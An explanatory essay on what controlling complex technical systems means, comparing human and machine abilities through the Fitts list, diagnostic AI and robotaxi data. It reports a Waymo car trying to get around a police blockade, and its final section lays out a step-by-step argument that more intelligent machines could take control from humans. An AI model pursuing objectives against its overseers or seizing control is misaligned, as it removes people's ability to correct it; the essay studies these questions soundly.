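# Can Humans Control Complex Technical Systems, and Who Is in Control?

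## What does it mean to control a system?

A complex technical system is a system of many interacting parts, including people, whose behaviour no one person can fully foresee from knowledge of the parts. Examples include passenger aircraft, power stations, automated stock markets and large AI models. People build, run and depend on these systems, but they have long disagreed about whether they also control them. Settling that dispute requires an account of what control is, and engineers, managers, psychologists and philosophers each have their own. It also requires a way to decide who is in control, because several people, organisations and machines usually influence the same system.

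When a passenger jet is cruising on autopilot, the pilots have chosen the altitude and heading and can change them, while the autopilot moves the control surfaces. The airline picked the route, the crew and the departure time. The manufacturer decided how the aircraft responds to each command, and the regulator approved the aircraft type for service and can ground it. Any of the five could reasonably be called the one in control of the jet.

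### Causing, influencing and predicting

Controlling a system takes more than causing a change in it. A gust that rolls the jet to the left causes the roll, but nobody would say that the wind controls the aircraft. Part of the difference is energy. *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* (Winning, 2021) takes up MacKay's 1964 criterion that a controlling input determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. A pilot's hand on the thrust levers meets this criterion because burning fuel supplies nearly all the energy, whereas the gust itself supplies the energy for the roll. But spilt coffee on an instrument panel might also change the engine settings with very little energy, so Winning also requires a systematic relation between the condition that the controller detects and the effect that follows.

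*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a philosophical paper that treats control as a kind of difference-making, gives a similar test for human action. A person controls the raising of an arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention to raise it, and if the same intention would also raise it in other similar circumstances. The second condition rules out cases where the intention raised the arm only by luck.

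Influence is weaker than control, because it means affecting what a system does without being able to steer it reliably to a chosen result. Passengers influence the jet merely by walking about. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) lists their movements among the disturbances that an automatic pilot has to cope with, along with gusts and uneven engine thrust. A passenger who falls seriously ill may cause the flight to be diverted without having any say in where it lands.

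People can predict a system without controlling it, and the reverse is also true. An astronomer can predict the sunrise to the second but has no control over it, while a good regulator copes with disturbances that nobody forecast. Ashby's test for an air conditioner is whether a person indoors with the blinds drawn can tell what the weather is like, in which case the machine is failing. Similarly, a good autopilot keeps passengers from noticing rough air.

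Responsibility is also separate from control. An airline may owe its passengers a hotel room after a snowstorm it had no control over, and an autopilot can control a plane's altitude for six hours without deserving praise or blame.

### The feedback loop

Most accounts of control start with the feedback loop, a cycle of sensing a state, comparing it with a goal, acting, and sensing again. A thermostat is a familiar example. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of someone who wants an office within 2 degrees of 20°C. Suppose the sensor reads 17.4°C on a cold morning. This is below the 18°C limit, so the thermostat switches the heating on. It keeps sensing as the room warms and switches the heating off near 21°C. If someone then opens a window and the temperature drops below 18°C, the thermostat switches the heating back on, even though it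 has no representation of windows.

Control depends on feedback, meaning information about the effects of one's actions. A heater on a timer that runs from six until eight every morning can warm an office as strongly as one on a thermostat, but it runs whatever the temperature, so it makes the office too hot on mild days. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) makes the same point about a drone pilot on the ground, whose control depends on current information about the effect of each push on the joystick. Without that information, the pilot can still move the drone but can hardly steer it anywhere. Feedback must also arrive often enough, since a thermostat that took one reading a year could not keep the office warm.

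The thermostat's goal came from somebody else, which also matters for the jet. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), a paper on law and computing, treats this as the crucial difference between control systems and agents. Designers or a process of selection over time give a control system its goals, whereas agents generate their own. Engineers do call the set temperature the thermostat's "goal", and Winning sees no harm in this, because we can explain how the room gets to 20 degrees by causes and effects alone, without attributing any purposes to the device.

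Ashby distinguishes the controller, which picks the target, from the regulator, which must obey the controller and bring the target about despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. The pilot and the autopilot fit these roles well, so the better the autopilot does its job, the more completely the pilot controls the altitude.

Some philosophers use the word "control" more broadly. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, argues that devices such as cruise control and camera autofocus exercise control themselves. The photographer controls the autofocus, and the autofocus controls the lenses. This disagreement matters little as long as everyone agrees that the photographer chose the subject and can switch the autofocus off. It would matter more if a device pursued a target that nobody had chosen or nobody could change.

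### Requisite variety

A control loop can work perfectly and still fail because none of the controller's available actions is sufficient, as when a heater is too small for a blizzard. Ashby's law of requisite variety quantifies this limit. Ashby uses "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities. His law sets a minimum on how many different outcomes remain when a regulator with a limited number of responses faces a given number of disturbances.

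Ashby introduces regulation as a game played on a table of letters. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row. Player R, for regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wants the same letter every time. No letter occurs twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

For example, suppose gusts push an aircraft's nose to the right by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, and the regulator can only do nothing or turn the nose 4 degrees back to the left. A sensible regulator ignores pushes of 1 to 4 degrees and corrects pushes of 5 to 8.

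| Push to the right (degrees) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error that remains | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The two responses have reduced eight disturbances to four outcomes, and no better strategy could reduce them to three. Each response turns the eight pushes into eight different errors, so it can produce a given error for only one push. Two responses can therefore produce the same error for at most two pushes, and covering all eight takes at least 8/2 = 4 different errors. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. A different pair of responses could make the errors smaller. Corrections of 2 and 6 degrees would leave the nose between 1 degree left and 2 degrees right, which any crew would prefer, but there would still be four possible errors.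 Pointing the nose exactly straight after every push would take eight responses.

Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. Eight disturbances are 3 bits, two responses are 1 bit, and 3 − 1 leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. His slogan is that "variety can destroy variety". The restriction on the table matters, because a regulator needs fewer responses where one response deals with many disturbances at once. Passive protection helps too, and *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on Ashby's principle, adds a term for it: V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. Here V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and K is whatever a buffer absorbs without any action. Ashby's example of a buffer is a tortoise's shell, and in the office it would be insulation.

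The law also limits how much disturbance a controller can handle per second. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of his exercises describes a ship whose bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and whose wheel can take one of fifty positions every second. Together these controls can transmit about 6.3 bits per second. If experience shows that they are enough to keep the ship safe, then wind, traffic and shoals together cannot produce disturbances at a higher rate.

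Ashby argued that Hitler's control over Germany, often called total, amounted to the power of one man as far as regulation went, and he left it to the future to test whether this was true. Taken narrowly, the claim is plausible, since one person can take in and respond to only so much. But it leaves out everyone who carried out the orders. By Ashby's own account, a controller with obedient regulators can control far more than he could regulate alone, so his control depends heavily on whether they obey.

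### Setting goals and getting them

Gentry quotes Dennett's definition of control, on which A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever state in B's normal range A wants it to be in. A pilot can control a jet without being able to fly it backwards, because flying backwards is outside the jet's normal range. If A wants B in some state but cannot put it there, A to that extent does not control B, so control comes in degrees. Dennett does not restrict "wants" to humans, so on this definition an autopilot controls the jet's pitch, and the pilot controls the autopilot.

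Chin and colleagues find the picture of a controller on one side and a controlled thing on the other too narrow, because it hides the setting of goals. They define control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals" and then reach them dependably, and they exclude any goal that would come about without action. This definition rules out travel faster than light, which is not attainable. Winning the lottery is attainable, but no honest player can do it reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does.

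The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same person. A passenger who books a seat to Oslo and arrives there has set a goal and achieved it using the airline. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the passenger can be in control of that goal, but under Dennett's, the passenger does not control the jet. Both conclusions seem right, because being in control of one's travel is different from controlling an aircraft. People arguing about technology often shift from one sense of control to the other.

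Chin and colleagues then set out four conditions for being in control. First, a person or group must be able to set goals and change them. If a crew's destination closes and they cannot choose another, they are in trouble even if every instrument works. Second, the means they use must contain a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. Third, following a theorem by Conant and Ashby, whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of the surroundings to judge what an intervention will do. Fourth, the means must have requisite variety, which depends on what a system will do as well as what it could do. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard does not help if someone has configured it never to run at full power.

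Their remaining condition is that the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole closely enough. In their example, a delivery company wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time. It sets routes, schedules and bonuses, but the drivers, who have goals of their own, decide how to drive. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work doesn't matter to the company, but a habit of dropping parcels at the wrong door does. Chin and colleagues think the company faces a trade-off that is hard to escape. Drivers with more discretion can deal with more surprises, such as a closed road, but they can also do more things the company does not want. If the company removes that discretion, it gains obedience but loses requisite variety. This is one reason Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has absolute control.

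Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, would reject this whole approach. They hold that outsiders can disturb a political or social system but never command it, and they recommend "attunement" to such systems in place of control. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement, which means watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, is very close to what a company does with its drivers. I think this reply is incomplete. If shaping the conditions reliably brings about the chosen result, it is control under their definition. If it brings about some result, but not reliably the chosen one, it is influence. Whether a given market or parliament can be controlled or only influenced in this way is a question of fact that neither side can settle by its choice of terms.

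A weakness of this definition is its loose standards. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets a goal determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", and they allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour. They even count the whole field of mathematics as setting and achieving goals. This makes it easy to find a controller almost anywhere, and a group that keeps lowering its aims could stay "in control" for a long time while getting less and less of what it once wanted. The definition works best where someone has stated the goal beforehand.

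### Who controls the jet?

In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) draws two distinctions that help with the jet. Control can be more or less direct. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction directly, and a person who instructs a chauffeur controls it indirectly. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and when tired, while a poor one may keep it only on a dry road when rested. The two distinctions are independent, so a passenger with an excellent chauffeur may have more robust control over the journey than a nervous beginner at the wheel.

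Nyholm also lists five dimensions along which control varies:

- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions
- how well one understands it
- whether one can monitor it
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely and how often
- whether one can change it or stop it

A person who has all five in full, across a wide range of circumstances, has as much control as anyone can have. Usually, several people each have some of them.

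Control of the jet is divided roughly by level. Ashby observed that a very large system has no single behaviour independent of a given observer, because each observer attends to different variables. A bridge engineer, for example, works with girders and ignores the atoms. Similarly, the autopilot, the crew and the airline each use different facts about the same aircraft.

| Level | Who acts at it | What they steer | How soon they can correct |
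|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | The autopilot, or a pilot flying by hand | Pitch, roll and yaw | At once |
| Supervising | The pilots | Altitude, heading, whether the autopilot stays on | Seconds to minutes |
| Designing | The manufacturer | The responses that the aircraft has available | Months to years |
| Deciding on use | The airline and the regulator | Whether this flight, or this type of aircraft, flies | Hours to years |

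Chin and colleagues hold that control always depends on whose control is in question and at what level, and the jet example supports this. If the autopilot disconnects in turbulence and a pilot takes over from the machine, the airline's goal of landing in Oslo by noon is unaffected. If the airport at Oslo closes, the airline loses control of its timetable while the crew still has full control of the aircraft. The phrase "we are in control" is therefore incomplete without a goal and a definition of "we". As the computer scientist Edward Lee (2022) pointed out in *Are We In Control?*, "we" could mean all of humanity, engineers, business leaders or users.

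The levels also connect. In a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, tsvibt (2022) describes how X can control Z by controlling how Y controls Z. A pilot, for example, controls the wings by controlling how the autopilot controls them. This is delegation, which means handing over a task while keeping the power to set its goal and take it back. Such control fails if any step fails. If a regulator orders a type of aircraft grounded, the order works only if airlines comply, and otherwise the regulator has influence but not control.

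The manufacturer's position is the hardest to classify. Its engineers decided how the aircraft would respond years before the flight, and they neither sense nor correct anything during it. They therefore have a very large influence on a single flight but no control over it. Over ten years they do have a feedback loop, because they receive reports of faults and can change the design.

Using a machine does not settle who controls it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, by the blogger aelkus, retells a story by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager who cannot afford to replace her old laptop or buy protection for it. Without her knowledge, the laptop records her through its camera, microphone and keyboard. Although Jessica operates the laptop, the person who receives the recordings gets what he wants from it.

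Nobody has all five of Nyholm's dimensions of control over the jet in full. The pilots can monitor and intervene, but the engineers who wrote the flight software understand it better than they do. The airline decides where the aircraft goes but cannot operate the controls. The regulator can ground every aircraft of the type but cannot steer any of them. So when a goal is missed, where to look for the cause depends on the goal. If one jet leaves its altitude, investigators have reason to start in its cockpit. If every jet of the type does so in the same conditions, the crews probably had little chance of preventing it, but the designers could have.

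## How do human and machine thinking differ, and which differences still hold?

Engineers who divide the work of a cockpit or control room between people and machines usually ask what each does well. Arguments about control often start from this comparison, although being better at a task is not the same as controlling it. In 1951 a group of American psychologists compared people and machines for air traffic control, and engineers have repeated, extended and criticised their answer ever since. The psychologists credited people with judgement, flexibility and skill at recognising patterns, and machines with speed, strength and endurance. Machines can now do much of what the psychologists thought people did better, although the tests that show this leave out more than readers might assume from the scores.

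### The Fitts list

In 1950 aircraft were queuing over busy American airports, occasionally for hours. The government's Air Navigation Development Board was planning a better traffic-control system, and it funded ten psychologists to identify what research on the people involved would be needed. The system might be fully automatic, or it might leave controllers in charge with better displays, so the group had to ask what people should do in it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) summed up the group's answer in eleven statements, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

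| People do better at | Machines of 1951 do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
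| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists were more careful than many people who later copied the table. They called some of their statements little better than informed opinion, and they warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. The left-hand column therefore describes partly people and partly what engineers could not yet make. The psychologists also left cost out of the comparison, and they advised against having people watch automatic equipment, because people doing that job grow bored and inattentive.

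### Speed, memory and consistency

Speed is the difference that most clearly still holds, because machines were already faster than people and their lead has grown. A person needs at least a tenth of a second, and usually longer, to start moving a control after a signal. Fitts cites an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin. Autopilots of the time needed far less, and computers have since become about a billion times faster, while human reaction times have not changed.

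The advantage in long-term memory has shifted from people to machines. In 1951 a machine could hold a number and erase it completely, which people do badly, but only people could store years of experience and recall the relevant part when needed. Fitts and his colleagues attributed good judgement largely to this kind of recall. An experienced controller who faces a new sort of emergency draws on similar ones he has seen or heard about. Diagnosing a rare illness is much the same, since the doctor has to think of a disease they may never have seen.

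Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science* in October 2026. The system uses a language model, an AI program that learns from large amounts of text, to play a panel of doctors who challenge one another's conclusions. It starts with a short description of a patient, chooses questions and tests, and revises its possible diagnoses as results come in. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference works and 22% for those without them. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The tests it ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the doctors chose, according to estimates in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft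 Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that the 21 doctors in the 2025 version of the study scored 19.9% against the machine's 85%, but could not use textbooks, search engines or colleagues. In the new study, reference works helped the doctors, but they still scored less than half as high as the machine. This addresses part of the objection, but the study still compares a lone generalist with a program that imitates a panel, on cases that a generalist would normally send to a specialist.

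The emergency cases also have weaknesses. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the researchers chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the files, they corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed files contain errors at the same rate, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% against them. So the machine is much better at naming a disease from a written record, but nobody yet knows whether patients would do better under its care. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system directly.

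Consistency was a strength of machines in 1951, and it has proved valuable on the road because a machine never drives tired or drunk. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's figure for the same reduction, 841 fewer crashes. Together, these figures work out to about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

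The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found much the same in an earlier set of about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the institute's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, counting only crashes that a driver would typically report. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had not driven much.

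The human average in these comparisons includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, many in old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to outperform. In the institute's data, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slow crashes hurt fewer people. These differences probably do not explain all of a gap this large, but because of them we cannot safely assume the same gap on faster roads.

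Language models lack some of the consistency that Fitts and his colleagues took for granted in machines. The same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so careful researchers run each test several times.

### Context, tacit knowledge and improvisation

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. One of the cars tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had been running them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

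Any driver can misread a row of cones, but most would understand why police cars were blocking the road, even if no driving lesson had covered it. The incident also shows a drawback of consistency. When one person misreads a scene, other drivers usually don't, but cars that share software may all make the same mistake, which gave the state a reason to restrict the whole fleet. Crash statistics barely reflect such events, and Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University cited by Infobae, complains that these totals understate odd cases and minor incidents.

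In *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) proposed an "Un-Fitts list", a rival to the Fitts list that centred on context. They held that a machine can notice a change only if it fits the categories the machine already has, and that the machine does not know its model of the world is only a model. People know that their own models are only models, so they can repair the machine's categories when the world changes. The freeway closure fits this account well. As a general claim about machines it now looks too strong, because MAI-DxO revises its view of a case with each new finding, and a language model does not work from a fixed set of categories. The weakness they described shows up mainly in unusual situations, which are rare in tests.

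Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Fitts's example is recognising one's own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Engineers in 1951 built machines by specifying procedures, so they had to leave people any task that nobody could specify, and Fitts and his colleagues concluded that judgement was one of these. Machine learning removed the need to specify procedures. A program can now learn regularities from millions of examples without anyone writing them down, and it routinely recognises dusty cars. Fitts and his colleagues also wrote that no one had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, which means forming general rules from many observations. Induction has since become the main method of AI.

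However, some tacit knowledge never gets into the examples. A nurse may sense that a patient is hiding something without recording it in the file. In the diagnosis study, a program took the place of patients and answered the system's questions in writing from existing records. Libnanews notes that where a record held no answer, the program could generate one that nobody had observed in the patient. Doctors who are good at drawing out a frightened or confused person could not use that skill.

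In 1951, improvisation also seemed to be a secure human advantage. Fitts and his colleagues thought a machine would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned. Their evidence was partly hearsay. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed people believed that human operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and his colleagues doubted that this was true everywhere. Present systems do try things that nobody planned in detail. The car that tried to get around the highway patrol was, in a way, being flexible, whereas a more rigid machine would have stopped and waited.

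In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the variability of human work, which engineers wrongly treat as a source of error, fills the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. But people can fill that gap only if they know enough about the system. Boeing put software into its 737 MAX airliner that could push the nose down, did not tell the pilots about it, and insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. In two fatal crashes, the crews had little chance of improvising a way out.

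### Emotion and moral judgement

The Fitts list does not mention emotion, which many people would now name first among the differences. Knowing about feelings is different from having them, and researchers have so far tested machines mainly on the knowledge. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each question describes a situation and offers a choice of answers. In one, a colleague in tears tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options range from cancelling the meeting and having a coffee with him to telling him that the meeting is extremely important.

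Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for all five tests, and 467 people took old and new versions. The new versions were as difficult as the old ones, and people's scores on the two correlated at 0.46.

The human baseline consisted largely of students and online workers, so the results do not show that the models outperform counsellors or diplomats. Experts or psychological theories determined the correct answers, so a high score shows agreement with those experts or theories. Because the full question lists of several tests are on the web, the models may have seen some of them in training, although their success on the new questions suggests that they had done more than memorize answers. The multiple-choice format also makes the tests much easier than real situations,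 since people have no list of five options when a colleague starts to cry. Still, stronger models have since replaced all six, and knowledge of emotions, as these tests measure it, is no longer a human advantage.

Emotions and a grasp of context are harder to weigh, because either can improve a decision or ruin it. Two military incidents of the 1980s show this. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The computers reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later spoke of a gut feeling as well, and said he had put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. He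 was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors.

Petrov drew on context that the warning system did not have, and he may have saved many lives. But if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have deprived his country of minutes of warning. He also believed that other officers on his team, who had only a military education, would have passed on the alarm, so his decision is weak evidence of what people in general would do in his position.

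On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had plenty of context, but it misled them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The crew took it for an F-14, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. It was actually Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing along its normal route. The captain fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

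The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Navy investigators attributed the crew's error to stress and to unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The equipment also contributed, because the large screens did not show altitude and someone had to read it off a smaller display.

Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both interpreted their instruments in light of what they expected. Petrov expected a real attack to be much bigger, while the crew believed an attack had already begun. A machine without fear would not have misread the altitude, as the crew did, but one that simply trusted the satellites would have reported a nuclear strike. Fitts and his colleagues had already called people notoriously variable under extreme stress, with some breaking down and others performing well. That variability makes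 it hard to claim that human judgement in a crisis is generally better or worse than a machine's.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) also tested moral judgement in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, comparing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is weaker evidence than the diagnosis scores, because a later test can show that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas these ratings measure what readers find convincing. Tactful, fluent prose would raise them even if the advice were poor. The ratings do count against the idea that machine advice on moral questions must sound hollow, but they do not address the objection that whoever gives such advice should be able to take responsibility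 for it.

### Are people and machines comparable?

All of these scores put people and machines on one scale, and some researchers object to this. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the various versions of the Fitts list but rejected the comparison. He argued that to compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's work in the terms used for machines, such as force, speed and errors per hour. Once the description is exact enough, someone can build a device that does the job better. The more comparable people become to machines, the less anyone needs them, so the method leads designers to remove people from every system. Jordan thought the two complemented each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

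Fitts came to share some of these doubts, and in 1962 he called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also wrote that if engineers cannot build a machine to match a person at some task, this only shows that psychologists do not yet understand how the person does it.

Jordan and Fitts both expected people to describe an ability before building a machine to perform it. Machine learning has reversed that order. Nobody can write down exactly how people comfort a colleague, yet language models pick the textbook response more often than students do. Machines may therefore be able to learn an ability even if nobody can describe it. Jordan is still right that a score covers only the part of a job that fits on the scale. The diagnosis study, for example, included no real patients.

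In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) attack a different assumption, that designers can move a task from a person to a machine and leave everything else as it was. The acronym in the title, which they use mockingly, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", and lists of this kind rest on that assumption. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

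Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients on heart bypass. The teams found that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only if they reconfigured the display before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed each sensor, and called up a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A table comparing how well people and machines measure blood pressure would have left out this work, which did not exist until the machine arrived. Similarly, a hospital cannot use the comparison of 83% with 36% to predict how a doctor and MAI-DxO would perform together.

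Hollnagel and Dekker also blame Fitts for the habit of seeing people as defective machines, and quote him as saying that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". But the sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, which the foreword to the 1951 report quotes to illustrate an outlook that psychologists were by then abandoning. The foreword endorses the opposite principle, that engineers should fit machines to people, and includes a warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour. The criticism may apply to later users of the list, but it is mostly unfair to Fitts and his co-authors.

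The list also has defenders, who argued some sixty years after it appeared that it is best read as a scientific theory of which jobs go to machines, and that it was never a set of instructions for designers. As a theory it is simple, applies to anything from aircraft to cars, and matched common practice, in which machines collected data and handled routine control while people diagnosed, planned and decided. The defenders found the alternative, advice to make people and machines good partners, less useful because it does not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular job and no observation could prove it wrong. They also showed that the 1951 report already covered problems that critics accuse it of ignoring, such as pilots losing their skill at flying by hand because they rely on the autopilot.

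They are right about the report, and right that engineers need some answer to who does what. But a theory has to account for new cases, and machines now do diagnosis well. The 1951 division of abilities no longer holds, though the rule that work tends to go to whichever does it better, human or machine, may well still hold.

### Having a stake and answering for the outcome

Most of these differences are matters of degree, so better machines can shrink or reverse them. Machines already outperform humans at long-term recall, pattern recognition and knowledge of emotions, at least on tests. They are also catching up with humans at handling unforeseen situations, but it is hard to say how far, because a test of such situations is difficult to write.

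Humans and machines also differ in whether they have a stake in the outcome. Petrov lived in the country that the missiles would have hit, and the crew of the *Vincennes* thought they were about to die. The satellites, the Aegis system and the Waymo cars had nothing to lose, and making them more accurate would not change that. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever have interests of its own, but testing how well a system diagnoses or drives would not settle the question.

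Having a stake in the outcome gives people a reason to be careful that nobody had to design into them, so passengers may prefer a pilot who is on board. But it doesn't make people competent, and fear for their lives helped mislead the crew of the *Vincennes*. Someone choosing between an anxious human driver and a self-driving car with less than a fifth of the injury crashes could reasonably take the self-driving car.

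Being answerable depends on other people, who must be able to demand an explanation and impose a penalty. Petrov's superiors questioned him and reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. After the *Vincennes* incident the Navy investigated the crew, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. In California the regulator acted against Waymo, and Waymo withdrew the cars. A machine can produce an explanation and its owner can switch it off, but as far as anyone knows, being switched off does not punish the machine. Legislators could change part of this, as they did when they made companies liable to lawsuits and fines, but a higher test score would not.

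## Does being faster or better at a task put the machine in control?

Microsoft's diagnostic system diagnoses diseases more accurately than generalist doctors do, and Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Some computer scientists expect that machines will also have control once they outperform people at nearly everything. Their critics reply that control doesn't require superior skill, since patients direct surgeons and airlines direct pilots without being able to do the work themselves.

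### The argument from intelligence

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity can stay safely in control while it benefits from a superior intelligence, and concludes that it cannot have both complete control and safety. Among the statements he collects is one that humans control tigers "not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter", and might lose control if they stopped being the smartest on the planet. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reasons in much the same way, and quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected the machines eventually "to take control". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

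1. Humans have power over gorillas, tigers and other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. When the objectives of two parties conflict, the more intelligent party generally gets its way.
3. People will build machines more intelligent than themselves.
4. The objectives of those machines will sometimes conflict with human ones.
5. Therefore the machines will generally get their way in such conflicts, and so will be in control.

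Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He thinks the conflict arises because people cannot state everything they care about, so a machine that competently pursues a stated objective will harm whatever they left out. He does not expect machines to become conscious and form wishes of their own. His conclusion is milder than the last line of the list. He says people face the problem of keeping power over entities more powerful than themselves, and he hopes to solve it by building machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them.

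In a profile in the NZ Herald, Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", because gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Campanella (2024) traces the problem back about ten million years, to the ancestors that gorillas share with humans. The comparison shows that a large gap in intelligence can leave one species dependent on another's choices. But gorillas did not design humans, choose their aims or keep a way to switch them off. Humans also owe their position to language, their large numbers and the tools that earlier generations left them, and an unarmed person alone in a forest does not control a gorilla.

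Another of Russell's examples suggests that being better at a task is not enough to gain control. Some sceptics object that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this doesn't help them against humans. This is a fair answer to the sceptics, but it also means that the argument that machines could take control needs machines that are generally better than humans, or at least better at whatever wins conflicts.

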